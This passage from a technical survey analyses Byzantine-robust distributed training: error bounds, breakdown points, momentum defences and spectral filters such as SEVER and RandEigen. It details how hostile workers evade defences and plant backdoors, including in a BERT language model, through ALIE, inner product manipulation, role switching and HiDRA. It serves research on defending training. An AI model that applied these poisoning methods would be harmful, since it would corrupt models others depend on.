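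These coefficients are worst-case bounds and can rank rules wrongly. With 17 workers, 4 of them hostile, the formulas give about 8 for the geometric median alone and 23 after mixing. But when Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier in that setting, with very different data on each worker, mixing raised the lowest accuracy across five attacks from 58% to 75%. For Krum, a rule that selects one gradient close to many others, mixing raised it from 10% to 70%. The classifier reached 98% without attackers, so even with a robust rule, the worst attack lowered accuracy by about twenty points or more. These figures are optimistic because they are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training.

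### When honest workers hold different data

When workers hold different data, their gradients differ even without minibatch noise, so an honest worker with unusual data can look like an attacker. The bound above accounts for this through $G$, but in some simple problems no fixed $G$ exists. For example, if two honest workers have losses $\theta^2/2$ and a constant, their gradients are $\theta$ and $0$, and the variance of these gradients, $\theta^2/4$, grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from zero.

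Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the disagreement grow with the gradient. The mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average may be as large as $G^2+B^2\|\nabla F\|^2$. Putting this into the descent inequality gives

$$F(\text{new})\le F(\text{old})-\frac\gamma2(1-\kappa B^2)\|\nabla F\|^2+\frac\gamma2\kappa G^2 .$$

If $\kappa B^2$ reaches 1, the term that guarantees progress vanishes, because the permitted error is as large as the gradient itself. When $\kappa B^2$ is below 1, training slows by a factor of $1-\kappa B^2$ and the bound on the squared gradient tends to $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$.

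They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Suppose $F$ is smooth and strongly convex, with curvature at least $\mu$. To guarantee an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on every problem that satisfies these assumptions, an algorithm needs

$$\frac fn<\frac1{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon\ge\frac1{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

The breakdown point is therefore $1/(2+B^2)$, not one half. For the squared gradient, the corresponding lower bound is $\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}G^2$. A rule with the ideal coefficient $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$ would come within a factor of four of it, although they knew of no rule that achieves this coefficient. With 100 workers, 20 of them hostile, the figures are:

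| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Squared gradient no algorithm can guarantee to beat | Guarantee with an ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | $0.08\,G^2$ | $0.33\,G^2$ |
| 1 | 1/3 | $0.13\,G^2$ | $0.5\,G^2$ |
| 2 | 1/4 | $0.25\,G^2$ | $G^2$ |
| 3 | 1/5 | no limit | none |

The proof shows how a minority of attackers can prevent the server from finding a good model. It divides the workers into a first group of $f$, a middle group of $n-2f$ and a last group of $f$, all with bowl-shaped losses. The first group's losses are steep and centred on a distant point $z$. The other two groups' losses are centred on the origin, but the last group's are as steep as the first's and the middle group's are nearly flat. If the last group are the attackers, the best model for the honest workers is near $z$, because the middle group's losses barely pull it towards the origin. If the first group are the attackers,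 the best model is the origin. The server receives the same losses in both cases, so it cannot choose a model that is good in both. $B$ limits how flat the middle group's losses can be compared with the steep ones. At the breakdown point that limit no longer helps, and $z$ can be arbitrarily far from the origin.

In an experiment with ten honest workers who each held examples of a single digit, four aggregation rules combined with mixing all failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were hostile, even though the attackers only reversed their gradients. A quarter is the breakdown point for $B^2=2$, but $B$ is difficult to estimate for a real problem. For convex losses, the paper's general bound allows $B^2$ to be as large as $2L_{\max}/\mu-1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of any worker's loss. If $L_{\max}/\mu$ is 100, that bound on its own guarantees a breakdown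 point of only about 0.5%.

According to *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, when honest workers' data differ, an adversary does more harm by poisoning some workers' datasets completely than by poisoning them partially.

Gaucher and colleagues generalise these results by proving that robust aggregation is a case of optimisation with inexact gradients, where the squared error is at most a fixed part $\kappa G^2$ plus a fraction $\kappa B^2$ of the squared gradient. Standard theorems about inexact gradients give the best possible error floor up to a constant factor, without any argument specific to attackers. The same analysis covers accelerated methods, which need a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{L/\mu}$, compared with $L/\mu$ for gradient descent. The accelerated method in the paper reaches an error floor of the same order, but in the worst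 case it tolerates a hostile fraction of order only $(L/\mu)^{-1.5}$, compared with $(L/\mu)^{-1}$ for gradient descent. If $L/\mu=100$, that is about 0.1% compared with 1%, ignoring constants.

These results assume that each honest worker sends its full gradient. Gaucher and colleagues point out that with noisy minibatches, the server cannot reach the best possible error unless it also tracks which worker sent each gradient.

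### Small pushes repeated over time

Suppose the loss is $\theta^2/2$, so the true gradient is $\theta$, and 90 honest workers send it with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Ten attackers send values about 1.5 below the honest average. Roughly 7% of honest values are at least that low, so no test on a single round can reliably pick out the attackers. But they shift the average of all 100 values by $-0.15$ every round, so training settles near $\theta=0.15$ instead of zero. The median shifts by about $-0.14$, so using it instead hardly helps.

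Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every rule without memory has this weakness. Their theorem covers any algorithm whose output doesn't change when the workers' names are shuffled in each round. If there are enough workers, a fraction $\delta$ of them are hostile and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then there is a $\mu$-strongly convex problem on which the expected excess loss stays above a constant times $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, however long training runs. The theorem applies to medians, trimmed means and Krum, and it holds even when all the honest workers draw from the same data.

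Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested whether an attack does its damage by pushing in the same direction round after round. They used ALIE, an attack that hides small shifts within the spread of honest gradients, and found that its pushes in consecutive rounds had a cosine similarity of 0.94 even without momentum. When they reversed the sign of the push every other round without changing its size, training with the trimmed mean converged normally.

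In reply, Karimireddy and colleagues use momentum, which each worker computes and sends in place of its gradient:

$$m_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)g_i+\beta m_i .$$

With $\beta=0.99$, this averages over roughly the last 100 gradients and cuts the honest standard deviation to about 0.1 or less. A push of 1.5 is then at least 15 standard deviations from the honest average, so a robust rule such as centred clipping can limit it. To stay hidden, the attackers would have to shrink the push about tenfold. Learning is slower, because the average includes gradients from older versions of the model, and the model must not move far from those versions. The theorem therefore ties the learning rate to $1-\beta$, and both shrink as the planned run gets longer.

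For workers with identically distributed data, this removes the error floor altogether. Up to constants, the average squared gradient is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac1n+\delta\Big)} .$$

Attackers still slow training down, and adding workers helps only a little. Going from 10 workers to 1,000 makes this bound ten times smaller when there are no attackers, but only about 30% smaller when a tenth of the workers are hostile.

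Momentum averages out noise in the gradients but not differences between workers' datasets. When gradients are noisy and workers have different data, *Fixing by Mixing* proves a bound on the squared gradient norm in which the $36\kappa G^2$ term remains while the others vanish as training continues. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) extends the method with two layers of momentum and proves convergence when workers send compressed gradients, provided that fewer than half are hostile.

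### Attacks that use the defence's memory

The guarantee for centred clipping is much looser than its performance in experiments suggests. Let $\rho^2$ bound the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. For a hostile fraction $\delta$ of at most 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues bound the squared error by $4000\,\delta\rho^2$ plus what remains of the starting error. At $\delta=0.1$ the first term is $400\rho^2$, so we can infer little about a run of ordinary length from the guarantee of eventual convergence. They did not try to optimise the constant. Gaucher and colleagues give a newer coefficient for a related rule, $2f/(n-3f)$ when $f$ of the $n$ vectors are hostile, which is about 0.29 at the same hostile fraction.

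Centred clipping uses the previous aggregate as its starting guess, and Özfatura and colleagues built an attack that exploits this. Attackers who know the learning rate can work out the previous aggregate from two consecutive models. They send messages close enough to it to escape clipping, but pushed at right angles to it. Momentum makes the aggregate change slowly, so the pushes in successive rounds point in similar directions. In one setting the hostile messages had an average cosine of 0.77 with the previous aggregate, compared with 0.2 for the honest ones, so a check on direction would have favoured the attackers. The attack lowered test accuracy by as much as 33% in image classification. The researchers' remedy is to clip the workers' messages in groups, one after another, so that each group has a different reference that is harder to predict.

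The momentum defence also depends on the same workers staying hostile. In the counterexample from *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), only one of three workers is hostile in any round, but a worker that turns honest again still sends an average dominated by its earlier corrupted gradients. If the average spans 100 rounds, switching the hostile role about every 33 rounds keeps all three workers contaminated. The attack needs only on the order of $\sqrt T$ switches over $T$ rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues had noted that if the hostile set can change freely in every round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm. They suggest registering participants in advance, which stops one person from posing as several but does not stop an attacker from taking over different honest machines in turn.

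Sampling workers creates a related problem. If 20 of 100 workers are hostile and the server picks five at random each round, hostile workers will be a majority of the sample in about 5% of rounds. A rule that uses only information from the current round cannot defend against them in those rounds. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that clipping the differences between gradients, instead of the gradients themselves, can provide Byzantine robustness even when only some workers take part in each round.

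Memory can weaken a defence even without such tricks. In gradient tracking, participants in a network with no server estimate the global gradient by passing running estimates to their neighbours. Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, clip every incoming message to a ball around the receiver's own value. They found that hostile errors in the running estimate still add up, because nothing in the standard update makes old errors fade. They add a leak, which shrinks the estimate a little at each step. This bounds the accumulated error but leaves a permanent error floor that depends on the ratio of the clipping radius to the leak. The remedy also requires a limit on the total influence of hostile neighbours.

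### How realistic the assumptions are

The derivation assumes smoothness, meaning that one curvature limit $L$ holds wherever training goes, including wherever the attackers push it. Even simple functions can break this assumption. For $F(\theta)=\theta^4/4$, the gradient is $\theta^3$ and the curvature is $3\theta^2$, which has no upper bound. Starting at $\theta=10$ with a learning rate of $0.1$, one step of ordinary gradient descent lands at $10-0.1\times1000=-90$, and the next lands at $72{,}810$.

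Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, let the curvature grow with the gradient, up to $L_0+L_1\|\nabla F\|$, which fits earlier measurements on deep networks better than a fixed limit $L$. Their method combines worker momentum with a robust rule and then divides the aggregate by its own length, so every step has length $\gamma$. In the example above, it would move from 10 to 9.9. After $K$ steps, the smallest expected gradient size is at most a term of order $K^{-1/4}$ plus $4\kappa'G$, where $\kappa'$ is a version of the robustness coefficient that uses distances instead of squared distances. This guarantee allows honest workers to have different data, and the second term, which doesn't shrink with $K$, vanishes if their data is the same. The method also worked well in experiments on digits and a small language model, but these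 used simpler learning rate and momentum schedules than the theorem does.

The momentum theorem requires the minibatch noise to have a finite variance $\sigma^2$. Gradient noise in deep learning, especially in language tasks, often has heavy tails, meaning that very large values occur more often than they would under a normal distribution. Even when the variance is finite, skewed noise can make the median differ from the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues give a distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.75 whose median is about 1.26, and adding workers does not remove this gap. If the variance is infinite, the bounds that contain $\sigma^2$ guarantee nothing. Bolatov and colleagues explain how to extend their proof to noise with a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2 by changing the learning rate and the momentum.

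**A known number of attackers.** The server must choose $f$, the number of attackers to guard against, because it determines how many values a trimmed mean drops and how many neighbours nearest neighbour mixing averages. The guarantee does not apply if $f$ is too low, and it is weaker than necessary if $f$ is too high. Preparing for 20 attackers among 100 workers when there is only one raises the best possible $\kappa$ from 0.01 to 0.33. In an open run like the one Lidin and colleagues report, where anyone may join, the server may have no reliable way to choose $f$, since one attacker can register many times.

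**Similar data.** The theorems use $G$ and $B$ to account for differences between honest workers' gradients, but the server cannot measure either constant reliably because it does not know which workers are honest. Allouah and colleagues estimated both in digit classification with one class per worker. Their error bound was far smaller when they let the disagreement grow with the gradient than when they used a fixed limit. On a least-squares problem, where they could compute the constants exactly, the bound followed the shape of the measured error, but it exceeded the loss at the start of training when more than a quarter of the workers were hostile.

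### What the honest training loss leaves out

All these theorems concern the loss on the honest workers' training data. Performance on new data can be worse. To study how attackers cause this, Boudou and colleagues analysed how much the final model's loss on any input can change when one honest training example changes. With $f$ of $n$ workers hostile, poisoned data adds a term of order $f/(n-f)$ to this change. Byzantine workers can add at least order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ when they make up a third or more of the total, even against a rule with optimal training guarantees. With 40 hostile workers out of 100, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41, before constants. In the proof, the Byzantine workers watch the honest messages and switch to a different attack as soon as one example changes, which workers with poisoned data cannot do. Boudou and colleagues have no comparably strong lower bound when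 fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as a separate problem, and the descent inequality shows why. It limits the length of the error in each step but not its direction, so attackers can use all of the permitted error in directions in which the honest loss is flat. In the example with $\gamma=0.1$, $\zeta=0.2$ and $T=1000$, an error that always points the same way can move the parameters by $0.1\times0.2\times1000=20$, whereas the backdoor in the spam filter needed the code word's weight to rise only from 0 to about 1.

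Suppose workers who hold the ten poisoned messages train that filter together with honest workers. A median or trimmed mean of each entry would stop this particular backdoor, because every honest gradient is zero in the entry for the code word and the hostile values would be the only outliers. But the $(f,\kappa)$ condition does not require a rule to do this. It limits only the total length of the error relative to the total honest spread, so when honest workers disagree about ordinary words, a rule can meet the condition and still have an error in the code word's entry. In a large network, honest gradients disagree in nearly every entry, and even a rule that treats entries separately lets attackers introduce some error in each of them.

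The theorems also don't cover adversarial inputs, since $F$ measures the loss on the original training examples and not on perturbed copies. Honest workers could replace $F$ with the adversarial training loss, but that loss contains a maximum over perturbations, which can give it sharp corners, so it may not be $L$-smooth. Each worker can also only approximate the maximum, which adds an error to the gradient even when every worker is honest.

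## Filtering gradients in high dimensions

The small errors that attackers can add to each entry of a gradient matter more in a large network. An error of size $s$ in each of $d$ entries makes a vector of length $s\sqrt d$. With a million parameters, errors too small to notice in any single entry combine into one a thousand times larger. Spectral filters process all the entries together and can in principle remove the factor of $\sqrt d$, but they need much more computation, and the shortcuts that make them practical can bring the factor back.

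### The distance between honest gradients

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each entry separately. Krum compares whole gradients instead. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed it after proving that no linear combination of the workers' gradients, such as an average, tolerates even one Byzantine worker. With $n$ workers, $f$ of them hostile, Krum gives each gradient the score

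$$\mathrm{score}(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|g_i-g_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ gradients nearest to $g_i$. The server then uses the single gradient with the lowest score. An honest gradient has at least $n-f-1$ honest companions, so hostile gradients that are far away cannot raise its score.

Hostile gradients do not have to be far away. Suppose honest gradients have mean $\mu$ and each entry varies around its mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance from an honest gradient to $\mu$ is then $d\sigma^2$ on average, and the squared distance between two honest gradients is $2d\sigma^2$. An attacker who can estimate $\mu$ and sends $\mu+a$ will be at an average squared distance of

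$$d\sigma^2+\|a\|^2$$

from each honest gradient. Whenever $\|a\|<\sigma\sqrt d$, the hostile gradient is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other. With a million parameters the offset $a$ can be nearly $1000\sigma$ long, in any direction, and Krum will still tend to prefer the hostile gradient.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, called this room the attacker's leeway and built an attack that exploits it. As *Cronus* (2019) explains, the attack puts the whole offset into one entry and leaves the others at the honest average. A median or trimmed mean would discard that extreme value, but Krum accepts or rejects a gradient as a whole. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed Bulyan, which repeatedly applies a rule such as Krum to select $n-2f$ gradients and then takes a kind of trimmed mean of each entry.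 They proved that Bulyan cuts the leeway to order $1/\sqrt d$. It needs at least $4f+3$ workers, so it tolerates just under a quarter of them being hostile.

Rules that work entry by entry have the opposite weakness. In the earlier example with a single parameter, ten attackers among 100 workers shifted the median by about 0.14 standard deviations. If they did the same in each of a million entries, the total error would have length about $140\sigma$. Minibatch noise in the average of 90 honest gradients has a similar length, about $105\sigma$, but its direction changes from step to step, while the attackers can keep theirs fixed.

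### Attacks that stay within the spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how much damage small shifts can do. Its attack, ALIE, moves every entry by a modest number of standard deviations, which the attackers estimate from their own workers' data alone. As in the one-parameter example, no test on a single entry can reliably pick out the attackers. Krum does even worse. By the calculation above, a gradient shifted by less than one standard deviation in every entry has an offset shorter than $\sigma\sqrt d$, so it looks more typical than the honest gradients.

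Baruch and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers. Without an attack it reached an accuracy of 59.6%. In one experiment, a fifth of the workers shifted every entry by one standard deviation to stop the model from learning. In another, 24% of them used much smaller shifts to plant a backdoor, triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image:

| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy when attackers try to stop learning | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean images with the backdoor |
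|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

The plain average did best in every column. When a fifth of the workers shift their gradients, averaging reduces the shift to a fifth of its size, whereas Krum may apply it in full. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first stage can discard honest gradients and keep the hostile ones, which then make up nearly half of those left. Averaging is still unsafe, because one worker can move an average anywhere. In another experiment on handwritten digits, with larger shifts, the backdoor worked every time against averaging.

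Such attacks have more room when honest gradients differ more from one another. Worker momentum reduces this variation, $\sigma$, but leaves the factor of $\sqrt d$. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that when workers hold different data, honest entries already vary almost as much as a filter can tolerate, so a threshold strict enough to catch the attack would also remove honest workers.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduces inner product manipulation, an attack that uses the same margin to reverse the direction of the update. A rule may guarantee that its output is within a set distance of the true gradient, but if that distance is greater than the gradient's length, the output can point the opposite way. In one of the paper's examples, three honest workers send $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $0.3$, with a mean of $0.1$, and two hostile workers send $-4$ and $-2$. The median of all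 five values is $-0.1$, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though that value came from an honest worker.

Xie and colleagues proved that a hostile minority can reverse the median gradient on average when honest workers outnumber hostile ones by one and every entry of the true gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$. With $n=25$ workers, $f=12$ of them hostile, that limit is about $0.29\sigma$. A gradient spread evenly over a million entries can therefore be almost $290\sigma$ long and still be reversed. Krum has a similar problem. According to *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), its original guarantee requires $\eta\sqrt d\,\sigma$ to be smaller than the length of the true gradient, where $\eta$ depends on the numbers of workers and attackers. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so noisy training eventually violates this condition, and a larger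 model will tend to violate it sooner.

Xie and colleagues tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, and the median failed with 12 attackers and Krum with 11. Small reversed gradients defeated Krum, but earlier tests had missed this because Blanchard and colleagues used very large reversed gradients, which Krum rejects.

### Looking along the direction of greatest variance

An ALIE attack is hard to see in any one entry, but the hostile gradients all deviate in the same direction. Suppose a fifth of a large set of gradients are hostile and identical, each shifted by $\sigma$ from the honest mean in every one of a million entries. The variance of a single entry falls slightly, from $\sigma^2$ to $0.96\sigma^2$. But the hostile gradients are $1000\sigma$ from the honest mean along the direction of the shift, so the variance in that direction is about $0.2\times0.8\times1000^2\sigma^2=160{,}000\sigma^2$.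 If honest entries vary independently, the variance of the honest gradients in that direction is only $\sigma^2$.

More generally, let $\varepsilon$ be the hostile fraction, and suppose the hostile gradients shift the overall mean by $\delta$ in some direction. To do so they must be, on average, $\delta/\varepsilon$ away from the honest mean in that direction, which adds at least

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\delta^2$$

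to the variance. From here on, let $\sigma^2$ be the greatest variance of honest gradients in any direction. If the server can ensure that no direction has a variance above $C\sigma^2$, then $\delta\le\sigma\sqrt{C\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$. For $C=9$ and a tenth of the gradients hostile, the shift is at most $\sigma$, apart from any error caused by removing honest gradients. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound.

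A spectral filter enforces such a limit in five steps:

1. Centre the gradients by subtracting their average from each one.
2. Find the unit vector $v$ along which the centred gradients have the greatest variance.
3. Score each gradient by its squared component along $v$, which is $\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$.
4. If the variance along $v$ is too large, remove gradients with high scores.
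5. Recalculate the average and the direction from the remaining gradients, and repeat until the variance is acceptable.

The filter has to be repeated because it examines only one direction at a time, and attackers can place groups of gradients in different directions. In the version with a proof, step 4 draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and removes every gradient that scores above it, so a gradient's chance of removal is proportional to its score. As long as the hostile gradients account for more than half of the total score, the filter removes more hostile gradients than honest ones on average.

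For a fixed $\sigma^2$, the bound doesn't depend on $d$, but $\sigma^2$ can itself grow with $d$ when there are few gradients. If a hundred random vectors each have a million independent entries, their variance along some direction will, by chance, be about 10,000 times that of a single entry. The ALIE shift above would still stand out, since its variance is 160,000 times that of a single entry, but the filter would have to tolerate much more variance than it would with millions of gradients.

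### SEVER

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) turned spectral filtering into a defence against poisoned training data. The method trains a model with any ordinary method until its average gradient is nearly zero. It then computes a gradient for each training example at the final parameters, filters those gradients, and retrains on the examples that remain. Filtering only when training has nearly finished saves computation, since a round of filtering takes longer than a gradient step and most rounds during training would remove nothing.

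The theorem assumes that at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ of the $n$ examples are good and that two conditions hold for every setting of the parameters that training may reach. The gradients of the good examples must have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and their average must be within $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the gradient of the true loss. If the ordinary training method can always reduce its average gradient to length $\gamma$, then with probability at least 9/10 SEVER returns parameters at which the true loss has a gradient of length at most

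$$\gamma+O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon).$$

When the parameters must stay within a fixed region, the theorem uses a slightly weaker condition at the boundary. Like the error floors for Byzantine workers, the theorem bounds the gradient, not the loss. For convex losses, Diakonikolas and colleagues also bound the excess loss by order $(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon+\gamma)r$, where $r$ is the radius of the region that training may search.

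The guarantee needs a lot of data. Under further assumptions, a number of examples proportional to $d/(\sigma^2\varepsilon)$, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough for the two conditions to hold with high probability. For linear regression, the paper's guarantee of nearly recovering the true parameters uses on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The experiments used far fewer examples. One predicted drug activity from 410 features with 3,084 training examples, and another classified emails from the company Enron as spam or legitimate from 5,116 features with 4,137 training emails.

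These experiments also used a simpler filter, which removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples for a fixed number of rounds. On the drug data with 10% outliers, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 for training on clean data. On the spam data with 1% outliers, its worst test error across 96 settings of a poisoning attack was 7.3%. The other defences had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%, and clean training had 3%. Several of those defences removed examples with a large loss or a long gradient, but the attackers' examples looked normal by these measures and could be detected only by the direction their gradients shared.

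With 3% outliers, SEVER's error on the spam data rose to 13.5% under the worst attack. The trained model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them. After SEVER removed the other outliers and retrained the model, it began to misclassify these emails, and their outlier scores rose. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks against which SEVER had performed poorly.

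This is good evidence for simple models with few parameters. The experiments cover ridge regression and support vector machines, which are linear, whereas the theorem also allows neural networks. Diakonikolas and colleagues also used the true fraction of outliers to decide how many examples to remove, and a real defender may not know that fraction. They note that real data often have a few directions with naturally large variance, which violates the spirit of the first condition. In that case, a filter may remove an unusual but legitimate group of examples as if it were an attack.

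### The filter that a server can afford

Divide-and-Conquer (DnC), which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), applies the same idea to gradients from workers. At each training step, the server chooses a random subset of the parameters and uses only those entries of the workers' gradients. It centres them, finds the direction of greatest variance, and marks the gradients with the highest scores for removal. After repeating this with several random subsets, it averages the full gradients of the workers it never marked. The server does not need to retrain the model, and using a subset of the parameters reduces the computation needed to find the direction.

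Random subsets are good at catching attacks that change every parameter. With 10,000 of a million entries, the ALIE example has a variance of about $1600\sigma^2$ along the attackers' direction, where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of one entry. Chance alignment among 100 gradients would give only about $120\sigma^2$. But attackers can hide a change in entries that the server does not sample, as Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*. Each subset has a 1% chance of including a given parameter, so five subsets would all miss a large change to that parameter alone about 95% of the time.

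Another way to save computation is to divide the parameters into consecutive chunks, filter each chunk separately, and join the results. This examines every entry, but *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) showed that the guarantee no longer holds. The paper classifies rules by their worst-case bias, which is the distance between the rule's output and the honest mean. The median, trimmed mean and Krum are weak rules, with a bias of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ times the honest spread. Spectral filters are strong rules, with a bias of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times that spread, if they can work on all the parameters at once.

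Existing implementations split the gradient into chunks of 1,000 parameters because they could not process all of it at once. They built a table of how each pair of parameters varies together and extracted the direction of greatest variance from it, which takes on the order of $d^3$ operations for $d$ parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. At that rate, finding one direction for a small image classifier with 320,000 parameters would take about two months.

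HiDRA, the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, exploits this. A filter has to tolerate somewhat more variance than honest gradients normally show, or it would keep removing honest workers. HiDRA raises the variance in every chunk to the limit the filter tolerates, which gives each chunk a bias of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The chunks cover different parameters, so their biases are perpendicular and their squares add up. With $c$ chunks the total bias is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon c}$, and since $c$ is $d/1000$, it again grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$. For 320,000 parameters there are 320 chunks, so the total bias is about 18 times that of a single chunk.

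A filter run on the whole gradient would detect that the small deviations in all 320 chunks come from the same workers. A chunked filter misses this for the same reason that the coordinate-wise median misses ALIE, except that its blocks contain 1,000 entries instead of one. HiDRA defeats the chunked filter, which is practical to compute but isn't covered by the theorem about spectral filters, so the attack doesn't refute that theorem. In low dimensions, where the filter can run as analysed, the attack's bias matches the theoretical limit, which confirms that the analysis is tight.

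In the experiments, 20 of 100 clients were hostile. Against the chunked filter, HiDRA reduced accuracy from 94% to 7% on handwritten digits, by 70 points on pictures of clothing and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks had reduced it by less than five points. When the attackers could see only their own clients' gradients, accuracy fell by 86, 65 and 26 points respectively, so hiding the honest gradients gave real protection only on CIFAR-10. Choudhary and colleagues did not design HiDRA to be stealthy, and they say that a defence built specifically to detect it could do so.

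They also argue that the computational obstacle is fundamental. For one class of inputs, they prove that anyone with a fast strong rule could also quickly approximate the direction of greatest variance, and the best methods they know for that problem take about $n^2d$ or $d^3$ operations, whichever is smaller. However, $n^2d$ is not large when there are few clients. The direction of greatest variance is always a combination of the centred gradients, so a server can find it from their $n^2$ inner products. For 100 clients and 320,000 parameters, this takes about three billion multiplications, compared with more than $10^{16}$ for the $d^3$ method, so a filter for these experiments did not need chunks. The obstacle is more serious when a trainer wants to filter very many gradients, such as one for each example in a large dataset.

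### RandEigen

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri et al., 2025) responds to HiDRA with RandEigen, a spectral filter that does not need to split gradients into chunks. RandEigen first multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces the dimension from $d$ to a number proportional to $\log d$ while approximately preserving the gradients' geometry. It then estimates the direction of greatest variance by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the covariance matrix so that this direction comes to dominate. It uses the reduced gradients to decide which workers to remove, then averages the remaining workers' original gradients. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its running time is proportional to $nd$, as is the time needed just to read the gradients.

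RandEigen also uses a different stopping rule. Earlier filters compared the greatest variance with a fixed threshold. The defender had to estimate this threshold from clean gradients, and HiDRA used it as a target. RandEigen stops when removing more gradients no longer changes the greatest variance much. It also stops after $2n\varepsilon$ rounds, or if fewer than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of the gradients remain. The defender still has to supply $\varepsilon$, but no longer needs clean data.

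In the theorem, the hostile fraction is at most $1/12$, and removing a few of the clean gradients must not change their mean or variance much in any direction. The expected bias of a version without random projection is then at most

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac2\varepsilon+2\right)\sqrt{\|\Sigma\|},$$

where $\|\Sigma\|$ is the greatest variance of the clean gradients in any direction. Lee and colleagues then argue that projection and power iteration change the filter's decisions very little, so the same bound should hold on average for RandEigen.

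The paper calls the bound near-optimal because, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, it does not depend on $d$. But the factor in front is large and grows as the attackers become fewer, from about 116 at $\varepsilon=1/12$ to about 900 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. For the paper's image classifiers, which have about 260,000 parameters, the weak rules' factor of $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ is only about 51 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring its unstated constant. The theorem shows that bias need not grow with the size of the model, but it does not show that RandEigen is safer than a median for a model this small.

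The tests are more encouraging. With 20% of clients hostile, which is beyond the range of the theorem, the results against HiDRA were:

| Task | RandEigen | Chunked filter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Pictures of clothing | 76.8% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Sentiment of text (BERT) | 92.7% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

BERT is a language model with more than 100 million parameters, so the last row tests a much larger $d$ than the others. RandEigen also reduced the success rate of a backdoor in BERT from 100% to 6.6%, although the chunked filter did almost as well, at 9.1%. Without an attack, accuracy was less than two points lower with RandEigen than with averaging. RandEigen took about two seconds per step, while the chunked filter took more than 30. Lee and colleagues found similar protection up to a hostile fraction of about a third. Above that, either accuracy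 fell sharply or backdoors worked as well as they did without a defence.

HiDRA is an adaptive attack on filters that process gradients in chunks and use fixed thresholds. RandEigen does neither, so HiDRA's failure against it shows that RandEigen has fixed those two weaknesses. It is still unknown how well RandEigen would withstand an attack designed for its own stopping rule. The threat model allows such an attack, since the attacker knows everything except the random numbers that the server draws.

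RandEigen's speed advantage also depends on the number of gradients. In the experiments with image classifiers, the random projection shortens each gradient to roughly 1,250 entries. With only 100 clients, calculating all the inner products between full gradients would take fewer multiplications than the projection. RandEigen's speed matters most when there are thousands of gradients or more.

Lee and colleagues caution that limiting bias is not a complete defence, because an attack might barely change each update and still achieve a malicious goal over the whole of training. An example would be slowly shifting the code word's weight in the spam filter.

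### Random projection before aggregation

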